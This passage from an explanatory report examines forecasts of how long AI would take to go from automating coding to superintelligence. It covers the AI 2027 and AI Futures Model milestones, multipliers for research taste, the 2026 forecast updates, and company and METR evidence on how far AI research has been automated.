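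Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave longer intervals. Four of them put the time from SC to SAR at a median of 0.55 years, and three put the time from SAR to SIAR at 1 year if the SAR arrives in 2027. Their median human-only time for the second gap was 11.5 years, well below 19, so they must expect much less help from AI. Dividing human-only time by calendar time gives an average multiplier of about 12 for them and about 64 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. The comparison is rough because it includes only three forecasters, but it suggests that the main disagreement is over the multipliers.

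A commenter on the essay reached a similar view. He thought the multipliers were too high and the human-only times somewhat too long. On balance, he expected a slower takeoff, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

### Whether something else would hold research back

The essay takes its title from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process can speed up when part of it doesn't. If researchers spend 10 percent of their time on something AI can't help with, AI can't make research more than ten times as fast. For a multiplier of 2,000, the part AI can't speed up would have to take less than 0.05 percent of their time.

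Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this treats research as a fixed list of tasks. They argued that an AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of progress even if running them still took half of researchers' time. The critic answered that AI research involves many activities, including collecting data and designing tests, and that good choices in one can't always make up for delays in another.

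He later withdrew the objection. In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the milestones refer to AI's weakest essential skill. An AI that can't do some necessary part of research isn't an SAR, however good it is at the rest. An SAR also works 30 times as fast as people, even on tasks where it is no more skilled than they are.

This answers the objection about unautomated tasks, but it also makes the SAR much harder to build. Greenblatt thinks an SAR would have to be better than people at basically everything except vision. In the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the critic said that 1.5 to 10 years is too short a range for people to get from an SC to an SAR that covers so much. If people needed 10 years instead of 4, the formula above would put the gap at about a year.

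Computing power for experiments is a more serious constraint, because even a perfect researcher may have to wait for results. The researchers interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected computing power to be a bottleneck even with a 900-fold increase in research labour. Erdil and Barnett, whose argument Kokotajlo and Lifland discuss, think r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for the need for experiments and data. If so, software efficiency would increase less than tenfold before the explosion died out.

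Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that their multipliers already allow for this, since they turn the SAR's 900-fold increase in labour into only a 25-fold speed-up. To go much higher, AI would have to learn more from each experiment. They think it could, because the best human researchers get far more out of the same chips than median ones. They see no sign of this advantage levelling off near the top of the human range, and guess that AI's research taste could eventually become at least 1,000 times better than the best humans'.

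The comments on the critic's second post include another argument for large multipliers. An AI company with OpenAI's chips but only 300 researchers, all no better than the median American in the field and working at a hundredth of the speed, would surely progress far more slowly than OpenAI. If having fewer, slower and worse researchers would slow progress that much, then having more, faster and better ones should speed it up. The critic found this helpful but still suspected that other activities would limit the speedup.

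The comparison may not work equally well in both directions. Slow researchers would leave most of the chips idle, but when the chips are already busy, faster researchers can only choose better experiments. Nobody has seen how much better experiments can get when something smarter than any human chooses them. The multiplier's rise from 25 to 250 depends on that improvement, which makes it the weakest part of the case for an interval of about a year.

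### Errors in the companion forecast and the limit on compute

Some well-known criticism of AI 2027's numbers doesn't apply to the takeoff interval. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the blogger titotal, examines only the forecast of when a superhuman coder (SC) will arrive. Lifland and Jurkovic found a bug in that forecast, which made the multiplier for AI help grow too quickly between the present and the SC and shifted their model's median date by about nine months. The correct method interpolates the amount by which the multiplier exceeds 1. This matters a lot when the multiplier is close to 1 but much less once it has reached 5, so it changes the formula's result for the gap from SC to SAR only from 0.40 to 0.41 years.

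Holding computing power fixed affects the slow end of the forecast most. If software improvements alone take AI from SC to ASI within a year, extra chips would have little time to matter. But if progress stalls, companies would have years to build data centres and train larger models. The forecast gives at least a 10 percent chance that ASI doesn't arrive until after 2100. This assumes that nobody adds to training compute for more than 70 years, so real delays would probably be much shorter. Kokotajlo and Lifland list fixed compute among the forecast's limitations, along with treating each multiplier as known exactly. Their later model allows compute to grow.

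## The AI Futures Model and its revised milestones

In December 2025, the AI 2027 forecasters replaced their takeoff forecast with the AI Futures Model, a single simulation of how AI automates coding and how fast AI improves afterwards. Computing power grows in the new model, and several milestones have changed. With Lifland's settings, the simulated time from the first milestone to superintelligence is more likely than not to be over three years, while the 2025 forecast put a similar interval at about one year.

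### A start point based on replacement

The new starting point is the automated coder (AC), an AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a company has an AC when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's December post gives a more exact test, in which a present-day company replaces all its human coders with the AI and lets it use 5 percent of the company's computing power. The AI is an AC if the company progresses as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI.

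An AC only has to match the staff it replaces, which is much less demanding than the standard for the superhuman coder (SC). An SC had to do the work of 30 copies of every coder at the company, each as good as the best one and sped up 30 times. With Lifland's December settings, the median date for AC was late 2030, while a run with every input at its median reached SC in December 2031. These dates aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that starting from AC instead of SC adds about a year to the interval.

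Human coders could still be very useful to a company that has an AC. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that coders at such a company would work about 20 times as fast with AI as without it. By definition, the AI alone would only match the coders alone. Both can be true if the AI does most coding tasks extremely fast but a few only just well enough, because people can then take over those few. A company that had just reached the milestone would therefore lose most of its coding speed if it laid off its engineers.

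### The milestones above it

The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has also become easier to reach. It must be an AC with research taste as good as if every researcher at the company were as skilled as the best one. The company can use another 1 percent of its computing power to run it. The SAR no longer has to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as human researchers, so the step from AC to SAR differs from the 2025 step from SC to SAR.

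The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) still exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median, but the gap is now measured in standard deviations. An AI's position on this scale depends on the share of researchers it would outperform in an imagined, endless supply of researchers like those at the company. That share corresponds to a number of standard deviations above the median on a bell curve. If the best researcher is one in a thousand, she is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and a SIAR is at about 9.3. No company has employed anyone close to that level, so its meaning depends on extrapolating from ordinary differences between people.

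Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), a new milestone, matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of thinking work. Under the exact definition, an AI placed in the present-day world with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare must be able to fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States. The country need not have enough chips to automate all of those jobs at once, but half of its AI computing power must be enough to automate any tenth of them.

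TED-AI resembles Davidson's 100 percent milestone, but some differences affect when it is reached. It allows a fixed 5 percent of exceptions, so a few very hard jobs can't delay it, and it leaves out the thinking in jobs that people can't do remotely. It allows three months of preparation, which is stricter than Davidson's one year. Its chip requirement is weaker, since Davidson requires enough computing power to replace everyone.

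Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must automate the same 95 percent of jobs and exceed the best human at each by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. The "median professional" is the median person if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, had trained for that job. Without this adjustment, the bar would depend on how many people each profession attracts and how good they are.

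These two definitions cover nearly all office work, but the model simulates only AI research. It places TED-AI a chosen number of skill steps above the SAR, with each step equal to the gap between a median and a top researcher. The AI Futures Project calls this conversion from research skill to general skill very rough. The interval from AC to SAR is therefore better grounded than the one from AC to TED-AI, even though TED-AI matters more to people outside AI companies.

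### Three stages

The same equations run throughout the simulation, but different parts of them matter at different times.

In the first stage, AI automates coding. The December version starts from the time horizons of AI models, as estimated by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. The forecasters extend the trend in time horizons until it reaches the length they think an AC needs. They adjust for slower growth in chips and staff, which would delay the date, and for AI's help with research, which would bring it forward.

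They also expect each doubling of the time horizon to become easier. If AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite by some date, and steady doubling would never make it infinite. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model because changing how quickly doublings get easier can alone move the AC date from 2028 to 2049.

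In the second stage, AI goes from AC to SAR by catching up with people in research taste. Three things mainly determine how long this takes:

- how much automated coding speeds up research when experiments still need scarce chips
- how good the AI's taste already is when it becomes an AC
- how quickly its taste improves as research continues

METR's own simpler model leaves out this stage and doesn't separate research taste from software engineering. It therefore forecasts only when AI research becomes automated, not how long takeoff lasts.

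After the SAR, AI can do all the research itself. Better coding helps less and less in this third stage because the company's chips are already running experiments. Further acceleration must come mostly from choosing better experiments and learning more from each one, or from additional chips. In some simulations, AI goes from SAR to ASI in months, while in others progress slows and AI reaches ASI only after the company has obtained much more computing power.

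### When better taste alone speeds up research

Better taste speeds up research, which then produces AI with even better taste. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how quickly taste improves compared with how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

The test uses the AI R&D progress multiplier, which the AI Futures Project now calls uplift. Suppose AI research is already fully automated, and hold both computing power and coding ability fixed. If each doubling of the multiplier takes less time than the last, better taste alone is enough to keep research accelerating. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity. Let b be the length of one doubling divided by the length of the previous one:

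b = 2^(d/m − 1)

Here d is how fast research gets harder, and m is how fast taste improves. If m is larger than d, b is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the one before. With Lifland's median settings, d is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so b is about 1.2 and each doubling takes about 20 percent longer.

To see how much this matters, suppose the first doubling takes two months. Ten doublings make the multiplier about a thousand times as large.

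| Value of b | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.7, roughly the 2025 forecast | 6.5 months |
| 1, no acceleration or slowdown | 20 months |
| 1.2, the December median | 4.3 years |

In the central case, then, AI's taste alone can't sustain an explosion, but the uncertainty is wide. Doublings get faster in 38 percent of Lifland's simulations, and in 17 percent b is below 0.7, which is at least as aggressive as the 2025 forecast. Takeoff in the new model is faster than one would expect from b alone, because computing power keeps growing and better coding still helps a little.

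The lower estimate of m explains most of the change from AI 2027. The forecasters based it on how quickly AI has historically moved through the human range on various measures, whereas in 2025 they worked back from a guess about human-only time. The new basis is better because it uses observed progress. But nobody knows how well progress on those measures predicts skill at choosing AI experiments, and the median is so close to the threshold that a modest error could change the conclusion. If taste improved 30 percent faster than Lifland assumed, b would fall just below 1.

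### How long takeoff lasts

Lifland published the model's simulated probabilities for how long it would take to get from AC to ASI, and his own estimates, which account for factors the model leaves out.

| Interval from AC to ASI | Simulations with Lifland's settings | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland's adjustment moves the median from above three years to below three, mainly because the model doesn't include AI's help with designing chips, making them and growing the wider economy. This help takes longer to have an effect than better software does, but a year of it might matter. It would matter most when taste alone can't sustain the acceleration, so he barely changes the chance of a takeoff under one year but substantially raises the chance of one under three years. He also thinks companies with vast amounts of AI labour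 could turn to research that needs fewer chips.

Kokotajlo makes a similar adjustment towards faster takeoff. He also trusts the model less on takeoff than on arrival dates, because few people have studied what happens once AI automates its own research. In December, he thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about any particular input, and he expected little such evidence in the following year.

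To compare the new model with AI 2027, the AI Futures Project measured takeoff from SC instead of AC. The new model gives a 38 percent chance of going from SC to ASI as quickly as the 2025 median of about a year. (This is separate from the 38 percent of simulations that have accelerating doublings.) With the same settings, the chance of going from AC to ASI in under a year is only 26 percent. Much of the difference is probably due to SC being a later starting point than AC.

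The new model also produces fewer very short and very long takeoffs than the 2025 forecast. The AI Futures Project attributes this mainly to growth in computing power, based on what it calls a shallow investigation. With a fixed number of chips, the length of takeoff depends almost entirely on b. Letting the number of chips grow removes many of the decades-long stalls in the 2025 forecast.

The AI Futures Project attributes the drop in fast takeoffs mainly to its new way of estimating whether research accelerates. Growth in computing power can't fully explain the drop, because more chips speed up research. More chips also make the result depend less on b, while the higher median for b makes the fastest takeoffs rarer. The forecasters still think the model underestimates the chance of a takeoff shorter than ten years, because it leaves out effects on chip production and the economy.

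Early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together in the simulations. Of the runs that reach SC in 2027, 35 percent have a lower b than the 2025 forecast, about twice the share among all runs. This is partly because some inputs increase the effect of automation both before and after SC, and partly because the forecasters deliberately linked the inputs for progress in coding and in taste. Kokotajlo isn't sure that early arrival and fast takeoff are really connected. If AC arrives late, companies will have accumulated enormous computing power, and the first AC may use it inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for quick improvement. Takeoff could then be extremely fast.

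### Moving the start point in April 2026

The April update moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the time between the two milestones hardly changed. Kokotajlo also made small changes to his takeoff inputs, which made his predicted takeoff slightly faster.

Most of the reasons concerned the speed of progress before AC. METR's newer measurements showed a faster trend, and recent models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

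Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thinks an AC needs, at an 80 percent success rate, from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The definition of AC stayed the same, but he now thought a less capable AI could meet it.

Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement brings AC forward by about six months, or less if doublings are speeding up. The effect on the interval depends on what else changes. If AI's research taste improves independently of the requirement, the earlier AC has worse taste, and the dates of SAR and ASI barely change. The interval then grows by nearly six months, a large change for a takeoff of one or two years.

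But the AI Futures Model takes the quality of an AC's taste as an input. If Kokotajlo left that input unchanged, his new requirement means that AI will reach the same level of taste sooner. The later milestones then come earlier along with AC, and the interval stays about the same. The similar shifts in the AC and TED-AI medians fit this second case but don't prove it, because the faster trend in time horizons also moved both dates. The reduction could therefore mean either a longer takeoff that starts from weaker AI or the same takeoff starting earlier.

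Forecasts with similar dates can imply different takeoff lengths, as a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* shows. The commenter first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After checking his numbers, he wrote that he was close to Lifland on both milestones, but expected AC sooner and TED-AI later. His medians therefore imply a longer takeoff than Lifland's, though he added that his views weren't very stable. The commenter is almost certainly Ryan Greenblatt, since a reply compares his forecast with "your post GPT-5 update", and Greenblatt (2025) had published such an update, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

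### Longer training and better taste in August 2026

The next update made smaller changes to the dates and more important ones to the simulation of takeoff. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) introduced two more ways to estimate when AC will arrive. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, or how many times faster coders work with AI than without it.

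Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Kokotajlo found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates, but the methods estimate only when the interval starts.

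A change to the simulation of training made takeoff somewhat slower. Previously, a better algorithm improved the simulated company's AI at once, but in reality a company has to train a model with the new algorithm before it can benefit. This delay matters much more in a takeoff that would otherwise last a few months than when progress takes years, so the change mainly makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

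New evidence on research taste had the opposite effect. Because of an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research, Lifland raised his estimate of the rate at which AI's taste improves, from 2.1 to 2.3 in the model's units. He also raised his estimate of how much more value a top researcher gets from each experiment than a median one, from 3.7 times to 4 times.

These inputs help determine m in the formula above, which allows a rough estimate of how the changes affect b. The estimates below assume that the value of taste grows exponentially with skill and that everyone agrees with Lifland's December estimate of how fast research gets harder.

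| Forecaster | Speed of taste improvement | Top researcher compared with median | Approximate b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December | 2.1 | 3.7 times | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 times | 1.07 |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 times | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4 times | 0.89 |

Kokotajlo and Halstead's medians imply that taste alone can keep research accelerating, while Lifland's imply that it falls just short of that threshold. These small differences compound with every doubling.

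Brendan Halstead, who first published his own forecast in August, accounted for the missing parts of the model by setting limits on the interval from AC to TED-AI. To allow for AI's help with producing chips, he gave each simulation an equal chance of a maximum of two years, five years, ten years or no maximum. He also gave each simulation a 25 percent chance of a six-month minimum, because real research has more sequential steps than a simple model does. The AI Futures Project had only just noticed the missing training time, and Halstead suspected there were similar delays nobody had thought of.

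The August forecasts also assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Earlier forecasts were unclear about this. The assumption probably affects the interval more than the start date, because an AC would give governments and companies a strong reason to slow down just as takeoff began.

A simpler method is to stretch the AI 2027 scenario to fit the actual pace of progress. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures were improving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that speed, the year-long takeoff in AI 2027 would take about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July they had raised the figure to about 75 percent, which shortens the takeoff to 16 months. This method assumes that progress will lag the scenario by the same proportion during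 takeoff as before it, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in chips and staff to reduce the pace.

### The November update

In November 2026, the forecasters moved their dates sharply earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the August model had put the chance of such a speedup by then at less than 4 percent.

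The November update focuses on SAR instead of AC. All the forecasters now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. Kokotajlo previously gave a 50 percent chance of a SAR before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. They give TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

These date forecasts also limit the interval from SAR to TED-AI. If SAR had not arrived by 10 November 2026 and TED-AI arrives before 2028, at most about 14 months can separate them. The forecasters must therefore give at least a 35 percent chance that the interval is shorter than that. This doesn't show how much their view of takeoff changed, because the August interval started from AC.

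To include the new evidence, the forecasters also kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about the right amount in November. In those simulations, the median date for SAR was February 2027. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the median moved later, because many of the remaining simulations had slower growth in AI's abilities. Selecting simulations this way probably favours fast takeoffs too, since the model links large effects from automation before AC with large effects afterwards. If Kokotajlo is right to doubt the link between early arrival and fast takeoff, the METR estimate is much stronger evidence about when the milestones will arrive than about the time between them.

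Other writers were more cautious. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that, according to data from inside OpenAI and Google, the tasks AI handles in real work are much shorter than such forecasts assume. METR found no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public report, as Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out. Outsiders therefore can't check the part of METR's evidence that matters most for how long takeoff would last.

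## How to tell whether a milestone has been reached

Measuring the time between two milestones requires dating both, and the evidence for a date is often private, indirect or late. Forecasters still place the later milestones in the future, so the evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns the two start points: AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, and the automated coder (AC).

To prove that AI has passed the 20 percent milestone, someone would have to show that it could replace everyone doing a fifth of the world's paid thinking work, at a profit and with less than a year of preparation. Nobody has run such a test. Instead, people look at how much customers pay for AI, what they use it for, and how well it does on samples of professional work.

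### What customers pay

By Davidson's rule of thumb, AI must add about $500 billion a year to world output for each 1 percent of cognitive tasks it automates. In the 2023 summary published by Open Philanthropy, he cited estimates that the AI market was worth $10 billion to $100 billion, and inferred that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of tasks. He acknowledged that AI might add more to output than the value of its sales, and that he didn't know how reliable the estimates were.

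AI companies' revenue can be far lower than the value of the work their AI does, because competition pushes prices down. Suppose AI takes over work for which people earned $10 trillion a year, and AI companies charge 5 percent of that amount. Their revenue is $500 billion a year. Someone who applied Davidson's rule directly to revenue would conclude that AI had automated 1 percent of cognitive tasks, when the true figure was 20 percent.

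Revenue can also exceed the value of automated work. Some customers pay for entertainment or companionship, and many pay for a tool that makes them faster without replacing anyone. An analyst who adds chip makers' sales to those of AI companies counts some money twice, because AI companies spend much of their income on computing power.

Revenue and economic growth measure AI's impact, which can lag behind its capabilities. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, model how the economy would respond as AI takes on more cognitive work. In their extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and economic growth rises to 15 percent a year. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. If AI were doing a fifth of cognitive work, we could probably see it in the growth figures.

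Still, revenue may be more useful for dating a milestone than for measuring a share, because it is growing fast. The AI Futures Project, which uses revenue as one way to forecast AC, notes that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, and expects growth of five to seven times a year. If total spending on AI grew sixfold a year, it would quadruple in about nine months. A forecaster who thought AI companies captured 5 percent of the value of automated work, when they captured 20 percent, would get the date wrong by only about nine months. If spending doubled every two years instead, the same mistake would put the date off by four years.

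That calculation assumes that revenue grows because AI can do more. The AI Futures Project points out that revenue also depends on profit margins and on the share of their computing power that companies use to serve customers.

### Tests on professional work

GDPval, a test from OpenAI, measures more directly what AI can do. According to Zacks' *AI and GDP Great Unlock on the Horizon* (2026), an investor presentation, it contains 1,320 tasks, 30 from each of 44 occupations in nine industries. The professionals who supplied the tasks averaged 14 years of experience.

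Such a test includes the same number of tasks from each occupation, whether the occupation employs ten thousand people or ten million, so the score is not the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. In the invented economy with five occupations, answering emails would earn a fifth of the marks, although it accounts for only 8 percent of pay.

Reliability matters more than the weighting. When Mertens and colleagues tested language models on text-based work, the models produced something a manager would accept without edits 60 percent of the time. Suppose a person needs an hour to do a task and 20 minutes to check an AI's version, and has to redo the 40 percent that fail. The average task then takes

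20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 minutes

The firm saves about a quarter of the time, but it still needs a qualified person for every task, so the AI hasn't automated any of them. Errors also build up when one task depends on another. If a project has ten steps and an AI gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it completes all ten without a mistake only 35 percent of the time, unless it can catch its own errors.

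Even an AI that beat professionals on every test question might not be able to "readily automate" their work. The people who write a test choose the task, explain it and supply the files. At work, somebody has to notice that the task needs doing, find out what the client wants and find the missing documents. An AI that can't do these things may fail the one-year condition. A high score also doesn't show that there are enough chips to run all the copies needed.

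AI could reach the milestone with a mediocre average score, because it only has to automate the easiest fifth of tasks. A model that succeeds on 60 percent of attempts overall might succeed almost every time at some tasks and almost never at others. A more useful measure would be the share of tasks, weighted by pay, that AI does reliably enough that nobody has to check its work. Trials in real firms could then show whether adopting the AI takes less than a year. But such a trial might itself last a year, so it would confirm the milestone long after AI had reached it.

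### What people use AI for

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks how people use the company's Claude models. For the edition published in January, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer questions about anonymised transcripts from November 2025. These included how complex the task was, how much freedom the user gave Claude and whether Claude succeeded. The conversations on Claude.ai covered more than 3,000 work tasks, though the ten most common tasks made up 24 percent of the conversations.

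Wide use doesn't imply wide automation, since a lawyer who asks Claude to reword one clause is using it for legal drafting but hasn't handed over the drafting. To get closer to what Claude could take over, Anthropic also estimated the share of each occupation that Claude can perform, weighting each task by how often Claude succeeds at it and how important it is to the job. If a task makes up 70 percent of a job and Claude succeeds at it 80 percent of the time, but nobody uses Claude for the rest, this method estimates that Claude can perform 56 percent of the job. By this estimate, Claude is proficient in large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. If Anthropic also weighted occupations by total pay, the result would resemble Davidson's percentage.

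The estimate could still be too high or too low. People choose what to ask Claude and probably avoid tasks at which they expect it to fail, so its success rate may be higher than it would be on typical work. Claude also judges its own success. But tasks that nobody brings to Claude don't count toward its share, even if only habit or the law stops people from using it for them. The transcripts are also from just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

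AI had probably not passed the 20 percent milestone by late 2026. The best evidence is that people still had to check so much of its work, and that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Low revenue is weaker evidence, since revenue could also be low because AI was cheap or firms were slow to adopt it. But none of these measures rules out that AI could already automate the easiest fifth of tasks, and all of them would be slow to show it.

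### Company figures on coding and research

AI companies publish figures that bear more directly on the start point in AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports, based on internal data, that as of May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebases.

The amount of code can grow faster than the amount of useful work. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks an eightfold rise in the volume of code overstates the gain in productivity. In its August risk report, covered in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

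People still have to review the code that AI writes, which limits how much faster engineers can work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. By Amdahl's law, if review had taken 40 percent of engineers' time before they used AI, even an AI that wrote every line instantly would make them at most 2.5 times as fast.

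In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the scale, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

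By August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents and used its own models to rate them.

The index measures how the company works, which may differ from what Claude could do. To reach AL5, an AI would have to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution with no person involved. A company might forbid this for safety reasons long after its AI was capable of it. The index could also overstate Claude's independence. Claude might do most of a long piece of work, with only two corrections from a supervisor, but the work might have been useless without them.

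OpenAI made a more specific claim the same month in *Research acceleration* (2026), announcing that by its own measurements it had an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks its researchers had given them, and left out tasks with an unclear outcome. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

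By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this ratio measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent might spend all day on something a person would finish in an hour. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had more computing power than before.

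OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was a tiny part. This is weak evidence that agents don't make important decisions, because a decision that directs months of work can fit in one sentence. OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue is more informative.

The most independent evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which prompted the November forecasts. METR spent 11 weeks examining confidential research, interviewing staff and studying the performance of unreleased models. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that benchmark scores had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training without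 human help.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, but less sure how far the result extends. AP reports that the speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and not to messier ones. A coding staff does both kinds, so AI could keep getting better at the graded tasks at this pace without getting much closer to replacing the staff.

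METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

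His argument is reasonable, but it means that the best evidence for a milestone may be what a company most wants to keep secret. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET at Georgetown University, concludes that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

### What would happen if the people left

The share of code that AI writes doesn't show whether a company has an AC, which must be able, on its own, to match what the company's coders could do without AI. A company could have AI write 95 percent of its code and still lack an AC, if engineers write the other 5 percent because the AI can't, and no model can train without it. Engineers at a company that does have an AC might still write half the code by hand because they enjoy it, although the AI could write all of it just as well.

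The kind of task matters too. Anthropic distinguishes between carrying out a task someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button, and pursuing an open-ended goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load. Its most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on. An AC must handle the open-ended engineering, but it doesn't need to choose the company's research directions.

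A company could test whether a milestone has been reached by giving the same projects to two teams, one made up only of AI agents and the other only of people working without AI. This is more realistic than laying off its engineers, which a company is unlikely to do just for a test. The human team will be increasingly hard to recruit, though. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study that found AI made coders 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

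Companies can survey their staff instead, but the estimates may be too high. In an Anthropic survey from April 2026, staff estimated on average that AI made coding four times as fast. METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions, and said its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

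These disagreements greatly affect the expected date of AC. The table applies Kokotajlo's simple extrapolation, with its five-month doubling time and threshold of 20, to each estimate of the current speed-up.

| Present speed-up in coding | Basis | Time until it reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | Low end of METR's study | 44 months |
| 1.2 times | High end of METR's study | 33 months |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months |
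| 4 times | Anthropic's staff survey | 13 months |

The estimates cover different coders and different AI models, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences. But all of them are far below 20. Together with the human help that OpenAI's agents needed, this is fairly strong evidence that no company had an AC by the summer of 2026, but much weaker evidence about when one will have it.

To tell when the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) milestone has been reached, someone would also have to measure research taste. The AI Futures Project reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" at research taste, but only on tasks with verifiable answers. Much of research taste is choosing between projects when nobody will know for months, if ever, which would have worked better. Outsiders could therefore disagree about when SAR was reached even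 if they had all the company's data.

### How errors in the dates affect the interval

Suppose the best estimates put AC in June 2027 and superintelligence in June 2028, and each date could be wrong by up to six months either way. The interval between them could then be anything from zero to two years.

Large errors at both ends are unlikely to add up perfectly, so this range is a little pessimistic if six months is the most either date can be off. But six months may be only the *typical* error. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of six months, the standard deviation of the interval is

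√(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5 months

If the errors also follow a bell curve, a 95 percent range extends about 17 months either side of the estimate.

| Estimated interval | 95 percent range |
|---|---|
| 1 year | Less than zero to 2.4 years |
| 3 years | 1.6 to 4.4 years |
| 10 years | 8.6 to 11.4 years |

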